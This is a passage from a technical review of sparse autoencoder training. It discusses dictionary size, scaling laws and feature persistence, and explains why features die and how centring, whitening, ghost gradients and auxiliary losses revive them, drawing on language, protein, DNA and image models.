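Larger dictionaries also tend to have more dead features. The best-known figures, now mainly of historical interest, come from *Scaling Monosemanticity* by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024). They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. They used a ReLU and an L1 penalty, and counted a feature as dead if it never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens.

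| Features | Dead | Remaining live features |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | 11.7 million |

The share of dead features rose steeply with dictionary size, but so did the number of live ones. Some of the largest dictionary's "dead" features may just have been rare. A feature that fires on average once in 10 million tokens has a 37% chance of never firing in a sample of that size, if its firings are independent.

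Compute depends on the product of features and steps, so at a fixed compute budget a larger dictionary means shorter training. Templeton and colleagues swept both and looked for the combination with the lowest training loss at each budget. That loss fell approximately as a power law in compute. The best number of features and the best number of steps also grew as power laws, with features growing somewhat faster. Templeton and colleagues used this analysis to set the length of the largest run, which still ended with 65% of its features dead. A run can minimise the loss for its compute without using every feature. They found that a low loss tended to go with interpretable features, but they called it an imperfect measure.

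Gao and colleagues published scaling laws for TopK SAEs in the same year. Their largest SAE had 16 million features and trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. Besides the compute-optimal case, they studied what happens when each dictionary trains until it stops improving. With $M$ features and $k$ of them active, they fitted the reconstruction error as

$$L(M,k) = \exp(\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_M \ln M + \gamma \ln k \,\ln M) + \exp(\zeta + \eta \ln k)$$

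where the Greek letters are fitted constants. The last term doesn't contain $M$. It is an error floor that no increase in dictionary size can remove, though a larger $k$ lowers it. They also found that the number of tokens needed for convergence grew more slowly than the dictionary, roughly as $M^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 small and $M^{0.65}$ for GPT-4. On those figures, doubling the dictionary calls for 50 to 60% more data.

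### Which features persist as dictionaries grow

If splitting continued indefinitely, every feature would be an accident of the chosen dictionary size, and a match between a feature and a motif would mean little. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that it does not. They assume that activations really are sparse sums of a fixed set of directions, which they call atoms. They then prove that an SAE with $M$ features, a low enough error and the right sparsity recovers every atom that is common enough:

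$$p_i \;\geq\; C \sum_{j > M} p_j$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, with atoms numbered from the most common to the rarest, and $C$ is a constant. The sum is the total frequency of the atoms that don't fit in the dictionary. If frequencies fall as $i^{-2}$, for example, the sum is proportional to $1/M$, and the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered is proportional to $\sqrt{M}$. Quadrupling the dictionary would then only double that number. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more atoms than the guaranteed number.

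The theory predicts that many features of a small dictionary will reappear in every larger one. Peng and colleagues tested this with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They counted a feature as persistent if it had a one-to-one match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, in each larger dictionary. In dictionaries of 4,096 features, 72.6% were persistent in one model and 69.4% in the other. When they matched features by activation correlation instead, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%. Common features were more likely to persist than rare ones. Larger dictionaries had about as many broad features as smaller ones, plus a longer tail of narrow ones.

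Broad features can still disappear for a while. Peng and colleagues tracked features for inputs that begin with the letter "a" and with four two-letter prefixes. The table gives the share of matching inputs on which each feature fires.

| Dictionary size | Feature | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | Broad "a" feature | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | Broad "a" feature | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
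| 2,048 | Separate feature for the prefix | – | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| 131,072 | Broad "a" feature | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 131,072 | Separate feature for the prefix | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

At 2,048 features, the separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" contain part of the direction for "a", as in the GATA example, and the broad "a" feature no longer activates on most of those inputs. At 131,072 features, the dictionary contains both the broad feature and the specific ones.

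Peng and colleagues varied $k$ along with dictionary size, using 32 for the smaller dictionaries and 128 for the two largest. When they gave the smaller dictionaries the larger $k$, the broad feature no longer disappeared temporarily. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active features. By contrast, their finding that features persist also held with $k$ fixed at 128.

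In the Claude dictionaries, Templeton and colleagues found features for Alcatraz and the Presidio close to the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Peng and colleagues suggest that such neighbours each contain a shared San Francisco direction, because the sparsity penalty was too strong for the SAE to represent it separately. They haven't tested this on Claude, but the explanation fits a result from one of their own models, where the median cosine similarity between the features for different "a" prefixes fell from 0.144 at about 32,000 features to 0.008 at 131,072.

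Peng and colleagues worked with embeddings of whole texts and name the residual stream as a natural next test. Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025) provide a partial check in *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, where they trained SAEs on the residual stream of a transformer that writes small molecules as strings of characters. Comparing expansion factors of 4 and 16, they found a mean best cosine similarity above 0.92 in early layers, but fewer features had a counterpart in deeper layers.

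The condition on frequency matters for motifs because many of them are rare. It refers to frequency in the SAE's training data, so enlarging the dictionary is only one way to recover a rare motif. Training on sequences where the motif is more common, such as promoters for a factor that binds there, might work equally well with less compute. Peng and colleagues found that dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their features, which suggests that changing the data wouldn't change every feature.

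### Passes over the data and activations seen

"Length of training" can mean the number of passes over a dataset (epochs) or the total number of activations the SAE is trained on, counting repeats. An SAE can be trained on 5 million activations in one pass through 5 million different ones or in 400 passes through 12,500. Both take the same number of updates, but the second provides much less variety. If a rare motif occurs three times in the smaller dataset, 400 passes present the same three sites 1,200 times in total, and the SAE cannot separate the motif from anything else they share.

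Language-model SAEs are usually trained on new text at every step. Templeton and colleagues made only one pass over their data, so more steps always meant more data. Biological SAEs can be trained the same way. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses 10 million protein sequences, or 2.5 billion tokens. But many biological projects make repeated passes over a much smaller dataset.

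Kalra, Paulin and Sedlazeck (2026), in *A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering*, wanted to separate real insertions and deletions in human genomes from sequencing artefacts, and trained SAEs on Evo 2 for the purpose. Weng, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *G4SAINT enables interpretable prediction of RNA G-quadruplex binding proteins*, used an SAE on ESM-2 to help predict which proteins bind a four-stranded form of RNA. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained one SAE per layer on Geneformer, a model that reads the list of genes active in a cell. Hou, Liu and Shen (2025), in *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, looked for protein motifs in the last layer of ESM-2. Their settings differ enormously:

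| SAE | Distinct training data | Passes | Features | Data kept out of SAE training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalra and colleagues, sweep | 5,000 variants | 400 | 2,048 to 32,768 | No separate set for the final SAE |
| Weng and colleagues | About 16,000 proteins | 3 | 10,240 | Test proteins |
| Kendiukhov, Geneformer | 1 million positions per layer | 5 | 4,608 | 100,000 positions |
| Hou and colleagues | 2.2 million proteins | About 1.5 | 40,960 | About 100,000 proteins |

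Kalra and colleagues compared 31 configurations, with $k$ between 4 and 128, on their sample of 5,000 variants. They chose 4,096 features and $k = 64$ to balance performance and efficiency, then retrained that SAE on all 40,437 variants. They do not explain in their methods section why they used 400 passes. The Evo 2 activations are 4,096 numbers wide, so the chosen SAE has an expansion factor of 1. If each variant supplied one vector, the 5,000-variant sample contained about 20 million numbers, while the encoder and decoder matrices of the chosen SAE have about 34 million weights. The largest dictionaries in the sweep had more than six features for every variant. Under those conditions, an SAE could lower its error by memorising individual variants.

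Kalra and colleagues held out a test set for the classifier they trained on the SAE's features, which guards against overfitting by the classifier. But the SAE itself was trained on the test variants, so the test doesn't measure how well its features generalize to new ones. Rejecting variants that activated features associated with artefacts gave an F1 of at most 91.1%, and the best neural classifier on SAE features reached 92.4%. Both are below the 93.8% that the original, unfiltered list of variants scored on the full benchmark.

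Some features were still informative. One fired on deletions, 98.7% of which overlapped annotated Alu elements, a very common human repeat about 300 letters long. This result would be more convincing if it also held for variants not used to train the SAE.

Weng and colleagues excluded their test proteins from SAE training to prevent leakage. They also grouped proteins by sequence similarity and kept each group on one side of the split, which is important in biology because two database entries may be nearly the same protein. In their methods section, they list the other settings (10,240 features, $k = 128$ and three passes) without giving reasons.

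Kendiukhov used 1 million of the about 4.06 million positions per layer to make training more efficient. Five passes in batches of 4,096 come to only about 1,220 updates, yet at most 70 of the 4,608 features in any layer were dead on the held-out positions. A short run need not leave many dead features if the dictionary is small. Holding out whole cells, or another cell type, would be a harder test, because all the positions came from 2,000 cells of a single cell line.

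Hou and colleagues trained for two passes but kept the checkpoint from step 80,000 because of its sparsity and reconstruction quality. At 40 proteins per batch, that checkpoint had been trained on 3.2 million proteins, or about one and a half passes. Setting the length of training this way is better grounded than picking a number of passes in advance, provided that quality is measured on held-out sequences.

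### Sweeps on protein and molecule models

Adams and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2 using 1 million protein sequences, varying three settings. They measured the effect by counting family-specific features. For each feature, they identified the family of the protein that activated it most, then tested whether the feature's activation could identify other members. A feature counted as family-specific if its F1 exceeded 0.7 on held-out proteins. They also sorted features by where they activated, such as at single positions, over short stretches or across nearly the whole protein.

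- Lowering $k$ gave more family-specific features.
- Enlarging the dictionary also gave more of them. The mix of activation shapes stayed about the same, although Adams and colleagues had expected it to shift.
- Across layers, family-specific features were most common in the early-to-middle part of the model. Features with long stretches of activation were more common in earlier layers, and those with short stretches in later ones.

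The result for dictionary size is weaker than it looks because it is based on the number of family-specific features, not their share of the dictionary. Doubling the dictionary size would double that number even if the share stayed the same.

The result for $k$ doesn't have this problem, since the dictionary size was fixed. Adams and colleagues suggest that family membership may be the most salient signal, and so the first thing an SAE represents when few features can be active. The work of Peng and colleagues suggests instead that a tight limit on active features may merge a general pattern with its context, producing one version per family. This would make motifs harder to find, because many occur in unrelated proteins. A feature that detected such a motif wherever it occurred would also fail the test for family specificity. One could test between the two explanations by checking whether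 raising $k$ restores a single feature for a motif found in many families.

Hou and colleagues chose their dictionary size by a different standard. MotifAE is an SAE with an extra loss term that encourages nearby amino acids to have similar codes. They trained it at several sizes and compared reconstruction error, sparsity and the ability to predict the effects of mutations. For the last of these, they passed the reconstructed activations through ESM-2's output layer to get a probability for each amino acid, and scored a mutation at position $i$ as

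$$\log p(x_i^{\text{mutant}}) - \log p(x_i^{\text{original}})$$

They then compared the scores with laboratory measurements. Reconstruction error hardly changed with dictionary size, but how well the scores predicted the measurements changed substantially. This is probably because squared error treats all directions alike, while the output layer is much more sensitive to some than to others. They settled on 40,960 features, an expansion factor of 32.

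Wider dictionaries can be worse in some respects. Varadi and colleagues trained SAEs with expansion factors of 4, 8 and 16 on about a billion tokens. The widest SAEs reconstructed best, and the model still wrote valid molecules more than 97% of the time when their reconstructions replaced its activations. But one molecule can be written as several strings, depending on where the string starts and which way it runs. When they rewrote the strings, the set of active features changed more in the wider SAEs. They infer that wider SAEs use more of their capacity to represent position in the string. The model was trained on only one standard string per molecule, so part of the change may come from the unfamiliar input.

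DNA allows a similar test because a GATA site reads as TATC on the opposite strand. If a larger dictionary has two features in place of one that covered both readings, a lower F1 for each may result from the split by strand.

### What to vary first

Before any sweep, it is worth setting aside test data by protein family or chromosome and centring the activations. The next section describes a centred SAE that beat one four times larger. Training length doesn't need its own sweep, since one long run with saved checkpoints shows when the held-out error stops falling. If the training error keeps falling after that point, the SAE needs more distinct sequences, and more passes over the old ones won't help.

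Sparsity, set by $k$, should be varied first, at a moderate dictionary size. Changing $k$ adds little compute to a run, while doubling the dictionary roughly doubles the compute. In the formula of Gao and colleagues, the error floor depends only on $k$, and the experiments of Peng and colleagues suggest that too small a $k$ can be mistaken for a problem with dictionary size. Once $k$ is settled, the dictionary can be doubled until the gains stop, and $k$ can then be rechecked at the largest size.

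If the aim is to find motifs, the SAE should be chosen by how many known motifs it recovers on held-out sequences. The researcher picks the best feature and its threshold for each motif on one set of sequences, then calculates F1 on another. Reconstruction error is too coarse a measure for this choice, as the MotifAE sweep shows. The increase in the model's own prediction loss is more useful, but only as a minimum requirement.

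Comparing the number of matched motifs between dictionary sizes requires two corrections. Features split in larger dictionaries, which lowers the F1 of each single feature, so the score should also allow a small, fixed number of features to cover a motif together. Larger dictionaries also produce more matches by chance. If a feature has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing the threshold for a given motif by accident, and features are independent, a dictionary of 4,096 features has a 34% chance of at least one false match and a dictionary of 40,960 has a 98% chance. Hou and colleagues left out motifs with fewer than 20 annotated amino acids for this reason. Shifting the labels to random places along the sequences and repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of the best feature, estimates the number of chance matches at each size.

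No such score exists for motifs that aren't yet in a database. For these, persistence across dictionaries is a reasonable substitute. A candidate deserves more attention if it has a close match in a larger dictionary and in one trained from a different random seed, and if those matches fire at the same places as the candidate in held-out sequences.

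## Why features die and what revives them

Enlarging a dictionary helps only if the added features stay alive, and the share that does varies widely between models. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained SAEs with identical settings on models of language, images, proteins and DNA. Almost no features were dead on GPT-2, an early language model, but a large majority were on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Within ESM3, a protein language model, the share of dead features ranged from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones. Most of the dead features were dead before the first training step, although the researchers had expected the cause to be a fault in training, such as distorted gradients.

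### A constant shift and a varying signal

At the start of training, the SAE's offsets are zero and each row of its encoder is a random direction $w_i$ of length one. Before the nonlinearity, feature $i$ therefore has the score $w_i \cdot x$. If $\mu$ is the average activation vector, this score has two parts:

$$w_i \cdot x \;=\; \underbrace{w_i \cdot \mu}_{\text{shift}} \;+\; \underbrace{w_i \cdot (x - \mu)}_{\text{signal}}$$

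A feature's pre-activation is the sum of a constant shift, which comes from the mean activations, and a signal that varies with the input and averages zero. Suppose one coordinate of the activations is always close to 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A feature with a weight of 0.01 on that coordinate has a shift of +10, and one with a weight of −0.01 has a shift of −10. Their signals have a standard deviation of only about 1, so the feature with the positive weight fires on every input and the one with the negative weight never fires. Only features with almost no weight on the large coordinate fire on some inputs and not others.

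Outlier severity measures how far the shifts dominate:

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the vector of the coordinates' standard deviations. This ratio is enough because, in $d$ dimensions, the dot product of a random unit vector with a fixed vector $v$ is approximately normal, with mean zero and standard deviation $\lVert v \rVert / \sqrt{d}$. The shifts therefore have a standard deviation of $\lVert \mu \rVert / \sqrt{d}$ across features, while the signal of a typical feature has a standard deviation of about $\lVert \sigma \rVert / \sqrt{d}$ across inputs. Dividing the first by the second cancels the dimension and leaves $\gamma$. The number of coordinates responsible also makes no difference, since one with a mean of 1,000 and ten with means of 316 give $\mu$ almost the same length.

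### How many features start dead

A feature with a negative shift survives the ReLU if its signal outweighs the shift on at least one input. Among $N$ draws from a normal distribution, one draw on average lies more than $C$ standard deviations above the mean, where $C = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/N)$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 100,000 inputs, $C$ is about 4.26. A feature is therefore dead if its shift is below $-C \lVert \sigma \rVert / \sqrt{d}$. Dividing by the standard deviation of the shifts gives the share of such features:

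$$P(\text{dead by ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

As $\gamma$ grows, this approaches one half, because in the end only the sign of the shift matters.

TopK sets a higher bar, since a feature has to be among the $k$ highest of all $M$ features on at least one input. When $\gamma$ is high, the shifts are so much more spread out than the signals that nearly the same $k$ features win every time. The bar is then roughly constant, at the shift that only a share $k/M$ of features exceed. That is $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1 - k/M)$ standard deviations above zero, so

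$$P(\text{dead by TopK}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

This formula is an approximation for high $\gamma$. At low $\gamma$ the bar moves from input to input, and in synthetic data the fit becomes close only above a $\gamma$ of about 3. The rate it gives includes the features dead by ReLU, because a feature that is never positive can't clear a positive bar. With $k = 64$, the two formulas give:

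| Dictionary size | γ | Dead by ReLU | Dead by TopK | Live features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 5 | 20% | 94% | about 480 |
| 8,192 | 15 | 39% | 98% | about 130 |
| 32,768 | 5 | 20% | 98% | about 690 |

Quadrupling the dictionary adds 24,576 features, but only about 210 of them are alive at the start, so enlarging the dictionary is a very inefficient way to get more live features on a layer like this.

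### The test on 454 layers

In synthetic data with a controlled $\gamma$, the share of dead features always rose with $\gamma$. Simon and colleagues also measured $\gamma$ in 454 model-layer combinations from 19 models and counted the dead features of untrained SAEs. The rank correlation with $\gamma$ was 0.89 for death by TopK and 0.82 for death by ReLU. Since the formulas have no fitted constants, these correlations strongly support the explanation, although they only show that the layers come in roughly the right order.

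The ReLU formula predicts how many features are dead less reliably when activations have heavy tails. In layer 29 of ESM3, the largest signal among 100,000 inputs was typically 8.0 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 4.3 for normally distributed data. Signals this large occasionally activate features with moderately negative shifts, which the formula counts as dead. Simon and colleagues therefore treat its prediction as an upper bound.

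Anyone who measures $\gamma$ should first normalise each activation vector. Large differences in vector length inflate $\sigma$ without changing which features rank highest on any given input. In DINOv3-7B, an image model, skipping this step reversed the correlation, to −0.61. Normalising makes little difference in ESM3, whose vectors have similar lengths.

Simon and colleagues measured only the residual stream, but the derivation uses only means and variances, so it should also apply to MLP sites. In the MLP post-activation, the positive mean of ReLU outputs should do little harm by itself. If a neuron's input is normal with mean zero, its output has a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.58 in units of the input's standard deviation. A layer of such neurons has a $\gamma$ of about 0.7, at which ReLU leaves practically no features dead at the start of training. A few neurons with large,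 nearly constant values would be a bigger problem, as would a coordinate of the MLP output that is always large. The extreme coordinates that Tzanakakis and colleagues found in genomic models are worth checking for this. One batch of activations is enough to measure $\gamma$.

### Why training repairs so little

The SAEs in these experiments subtract a learned offset from the input before encoding and add it back after decoding. Training could move this offset to $\mu$ and remove every shift, but this is slow in practice. A dead feature receives no gradient through its own weights, so it can revive only if something else in the SAE changes.

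Features that have positive scores but never rank high enough to be selected recover fairly quickly. Live features that point along the mean grow until they reconstruct it, then shrink, which lowers the score that other features need to be selected. In synthetic data with $\gamma = 20$, this took about 200,000 steps. But the same process also kills some live features by pushing their scores below zero. These new deaths cancelled about half the revivals at $\gamma = 20$ and nearly all of them at $\gamma = 30$.

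Features with negative scores on every input recover only as the offset absorbs the mean. When Simon and colleagues froze the offset, these features stayed dead permanently. With the offset free to learn, the results depended heavily on $\gamma$:

| γ | Share of the mean that the offset learned | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | about 99% | 200,000 |
| About 20 | about 90% | 2 million |
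| 30 or more | 50 to 70% | 2 million |

At a $\gamma$ of 30 or more, 75 to 90% of features were still dead after 2 million steps.

The offset learns the mean slowly for two reasons. The first is that inputs multiply the encoder's weights but not the offset, so a small change in a weight can represent a large mean, while the offset itself has to grow as large as the mean. An optimizer such as Adam changes each number by roughly the learning rate per step. At a learning rate of 0.001, 100,000 steps move one entry of the offset by about 100 at most, and the mean vector of AlphaFold3 has a length of about 80,000. The second reason is that features soon reconstruct the mean themselves, which leaves little error to move the offset further. With all features frozen and $\gamma = 20$, the offset reached 99% of the mean in about 120,000 steps, but when features trained alongside it, it had reached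 only 87% after a million.

The share of features that start dead thus depends on $\gamma$, but the speed of recovery depends on the absolute length of the mean. Layer 9 of ESM3 and the AlphaFold3 activations both have a $\gamma$ of about 15, and about 98% of the features on each started dead. The mean is 160 times longer in AlphaFold3, and after equal training 98% of its features were still dead, compared with 83% on ESM3.

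### Centring the activations

The remedy is to start the offset at the mean of the activations, $\mu$, instead of at zero. The score is then $w_i \cdot (x - \mu)$, so no feature has a shift. This mean-centring adds no overhead during training. It reduced the share of features dead at the start from 83% to nearly zero on ESM3, and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. In layer 24 of ESM3, where $\gamma$ is about 8, about 75% of features were dead at the end of training without centring, and almost none with it. Centring made little difference on GPT-2, as expected from its low $\gamma$.

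The choice of centre can affect how many features start dead. Simon and colleagues use the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activation vectors, because a few extremely long vectors can pull the mean away from the rest. The mean and geometric median nearly coincide on 15 of the 19 models. But in layer 16 of ModernBERT, a language model, 55% of features started dead without centring, 89% with the mean and none with the geometric median.

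Centring also improved the features. Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 Swiss-Prot concepts had at least one feature with an F1 above 0.7 in layer 24 of ESM3:

| Dictionary size | Without centring | With centring |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

The smallest centred SAE captured more concepts than an uncentred one four times its size. This may be partly because it had more live features. In a related run, an uncentred SAE with 8,192 features had only about 1,400 live ones, fewer than the smallest centred SAE may have had. But doubling the centred dictionary from 2,048 to 4,096 features added just 21 concepts, so a modest difference in live features probably doesn't explain the whole gap of 27. The choice of the 187 concepts also favours both columns, because Simon and colleagues kept only those that features of another protein model,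 ESM-2, had already matched at least moderately well.

For a second measure, another model rated the similarity of the inputs that most activate each feature. On ESM3, centring doubled the number of features that scored above 0.5. Dead features score zero on this measure, so the result again reflects both the quality of the features and how many are alive.

However, having fewer dead features does not guarantee a better SAE. Rescaling every ESM3 activation vector to a standard length reduced the share of dead features from about 75% to about 20%, but the resulting SAE captured fewer concepts than the untreated one.

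Centring helps other types of SAE too. In JumpReLU SAEs on DINOv2-L, another image model, it cut the share of dead features from 62.8% to zero. Centred JumpReLU SAEs on AlphaFold3 and on Evo 1, a DNA model, also had no dead features. But more than 640 features were active per input, over ten times the target of 64, so the lack of dead features in those SAEs means little.

### When a few directions hold the variance

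Evo 1 is the only model in which most middle-layer features stayed dead after centring. Centring reduced the share of dead features at the start of training from 96% to 73%, and about 58% were still dead after training. Four of that layer's 4,096 principal directions account for 99% of the variance, an extreme form of the low effective rank that Wang and colleagues linked to dead features in attention outputs.

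PCA whitening removes this imbalance. It rotates the activations onto their principal directions and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that every direction has the same variance. At the start of training, it left no dead features in any model that Simon and colleagues tested. These are the shares dead at the start in the layer of each model where centring worked least well:

| Model | Layer | Effective rank, % of width | Untreated | Centred | Whitened |
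|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 1 (DNA) | 14 | 0.07 | 95.9% | 73.0% | 0% |
| ESM-2, 3 billion parameters (protein) | 1 | 1.22 | 98.1% | 25.7% | 0% |
| ESM3 (protein) | 1 | 1.44 | 98.9% | 20.8% | 0% |
| ProGen2-base (protein) | 1 | 1.44 | 59.5% | 22.6% | 0% |
| ESM-2, 650 million parameters (protein) | 1 | 7.92 | 91.6% | 0.0% | 0% |
| AlphaFold3 | Pairformer | 8.13 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| gLM2 (genomic) | 27 | 19.70 | 49.0% | 0.0% | 0% |

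Simon and colleagues recommend whitening when the effective rank is below about 2% of the width. They calculate effective rank from variances, whereas Wang and colleagues use singular values, which are proportional to standard deviations. For standard deviations of 1, 1, 0.1 and 0.1, using variances gives an effective rank of 2.1 and using singular values gives 2.7, so the 2% threshold doesn't apply to effective ranks from Wang and colleagues.

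A drawback of whitening is that the squared error counts every direction equally, so the SAE has to reconstruct directions that barely vary as carefully as the main ones. Whitening also changes angles, which affects anyone who identifies features by cosine similarity. If two directions have variances of 100 and 1, the whitened directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but in the original space they become (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a cosine similarity of 0.98. Researchers who report a similarity therefore need to state which space they computed it in.

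Wang and colleagues proposed initializing the encoder and decoder inside the subspace of the top principal directions, which leaves the data unchanged. This worked for attention outputs, which have effective ranks in the thousands. On Evo 1, it kept features from dying only when the subspace had one or two dimensions. All features then start in a single plane, which defeats the purpose of a large dictionary.

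### Resampling, ghost gradients and AuxK

The older remedies intervene during training and leave the activations unchanged. Resampling periodically identifies features that have not fired recently. It then finds inputs that the live features reconstruct badly and gives the dead features new encoder and decoder weights suited to those inputs. Because it replaces the weights directly, it doesn't need a gradient to reach the dead feature.

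Ghost gradients instead act on dead features at every training step. After the SAE's normal reconstruction, a second pass uses only the dead features. It replaces the ReLU with an exponential, so even a feature with a negative score gets a positive value. An additional loss measures how well these values, multiplied by the features' decoder directions, reproduce the error left by the normal reconstruction. The gradient of this loss raises the scores of dead features that would help reduce the error and turns their decoder directions towards it.

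Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, an early comparison on language models, found a flaw in the original version. The gradient for each dead feature grew as the number of dead features fell, so the last dead feature could receive an update orders of magnitude larger than before. Multiplying the additional loss by the share of dead features fixed this and made the method about as good as resampling.

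AuxK, which is usually used with TopK, also uses the dead features to reconstruct the error, but it keeps the ReLU. In their experiments, Simon and colleagues count a feature as dead for this purpose after 256,000 examples without firing, and they give the additional loss a weight of 1/32.

The difference in nonlinearity decides which features each method can reach. A feature with a score of −10 gets nothing from AuxK, because the ReLU is flat there. Ghost gradients scale with $e^{-10}$, about 0.00005, which is hardly better. Antal, Csutora and colleagues (2026), in *TRAIL-UKB*, a catalogue of SAE features from a model of disease histories, use a third form for their JumpReLU SAEs:

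$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dead}} = \sum_{i\ \text{dead}} \lVert d_i \rVert \,\max(0,\ \theta_i - u_i)$$

Here $u_i$ is the feature's score, $\theta_i$ its threshold and $d_i$ its decoder direction. This loss pulls the score up equally strongly however far it lies below the threshold, so it can act on features that the other two can't. But it pulls a dead feature up whether or not the feature would reduce the error. Antal and colleagues did not report training without this loss, so its contribution is unknown.

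AuxK still helps against outliers, but indirectly. In the synthetic runs, it steadied features that were about to drop below zero as the threshold fell, but did not make the offset learn faster. This prevented most of the new deaths up to a $\gamma$ of about 20, but not from about 30 on. In layer 24 of ESM3, AuxK reduced the share of dead features from about 75% to about 25%, where it levelled off. In the worst models, it left at least 75% of features dead.

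Simon and colleagues ran no experiments with resampling. Resampling can make a feature fire again, but on uncentred activations the new feature may not be useful. If its encoder points at a raw input, the encoder's cosine similarity with the mean is about $\gamma/\sqrt{\gamma^2 + 1}$, or 0.98 for $\gamma = 5$. The feature would then have a large positive shift and fire on nearly every input, which centring the activations first avoids.

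Some features die because of training itself, and centring can't prevent that. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, an image generator, a centred ReLU SAE started with no dead features and ended with about 80% dead under a strong L1 penalty. Too high a learning rate can have the same effect. Ghost gradients partly help, but a weaker penalty addresses the cause. A high count of dead features before the first training step indicates a problem with the activations, while a count that climbs later indicates a problem with the training settings.

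The best remedy for dead features may also depend on where the SAE is trained. Google DeepMind compared resampling with ghost gradients on MLP post-activations, MLP outputs and the residual stream, judging them by the language model's loss at a given L0. In a one-layer model, resampling did relatively better on the post-activations and ghost gradients on the MLP output. This surprised the researchers because the output is a linear map of the post-activations plus a constant, though the two SAEs minimise different errors. They suspected that they had not tuned the settings well enough for each site, and did not recommend a method for either based on this result.

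### What the auxiliary loss can hide

Since most recipes include AuxK or something similar, a published dead count usually describes an SAE together with its remedy. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, trained SAEs with and without the auxiliary loss while testing a new way to score features. The ordinary score is a product of three things:

$$w_i \cdot x = \lVert w_i \rVert \,\lVert x \rVert \,\cos(w_i, x)$$

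A feature can therefore score highly because the activation vector is long, even if it points in a rather different direction. Most transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it, so that length has little effect on what the model computes. Naihin and Stambler replaced the score with

$$s_i(x) = e^{b}\,\lVert x_c \rVert^{a}\,\cos(w_i, x_c) + b_{\text{enc},i}$$

where $x_c$ is the centred activation and training sets $a$ and $b$. With $a = 1$ this is the ordinary score up to a constant factor, and with $a = 0$ only direction counts. Training settled on an $a$ of about 0.26 when all features shared one value. When each feature had its own, the average was 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5.

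With the auxiliary loss on, both types of SAE had practically no dead features in the main comparison. Without it, their dead shares after 50 million tokens were:

| Model and layer | Ordinary score | Cosine score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 7 | 54.2% | 0.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | 68.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 19 | 60.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 9 | 61.0% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | 82.8% | 72.4% |
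| Qwen3-8B, layer 27 | 78.3% | 28.1% |

The Gemma SAEs share one exponent, and the Qwen SAEs have one per feature. A published figure of 0% dead features can come from a set-up in which most features would die without intervention. The recipe already starts the offset at the geometric median, so a constant shift is unlikely to explain these deaths.

Another cause of dead features is the length of the encoder's rows, which changes during training. Features with long rows are selected on most inputs, which keeps the others from being selected. Naihin and Stambler tested this with AbsTopK, which keeps the $k$ scores with the largest absolute values for each token. With the ordinary score, 92.4% of features were dead despite the auxiliary loss. Fixing every encoder row at length one reduced that to zero. With ordinary TopK, the same change only reduced the dead share from 91.7% to 80.5%.

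The revived features were no more useful. Naihin and Stambler measured how well the single best feature could sort texts by topic, language and other labels. With AbsTopK, accuracy was 0.690 before the rows had a fixed length and 0.668 after. Differences this small mean little, because their tables give 0.53, 0.69 and 0.73 for what appears to be the same setting of the ordinary BatchTopK SAE. The main comparison is more reliable because it used three random seeds and 500 million tokens. Nearly all features were alive in both SAEs, but accuracy was 0.667 with the ordinary score and 0.813 with the cosine score.

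Naihin and Stambler attribute the gap to live features in the ordinary SAE that mostly detect vector length. Of that SAE's 64,450 live features, 55,789 had no counterpart in the cosine SAE, and 86% of these unmatched features' activations fell on the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors. A language model found about 20% of features interpretable in each SAE, so the evidence that the cosine SAE has better features comes from the classification tests rather than from interpretability.

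A larger dictionary does not solve the problem of dead features. With the ordinary score, tripling the dictionary from about 16,000 features to about 49,000 increased the number of live features by only about 40%, from roughly 3,700 to 5,200. The share of dead features rose from 77.4% to 89.4%. The formula of Simon and colleagues predicts a similarly small gain at the start of training, although features die for different reasons in the two cases.

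### Dead or only rare

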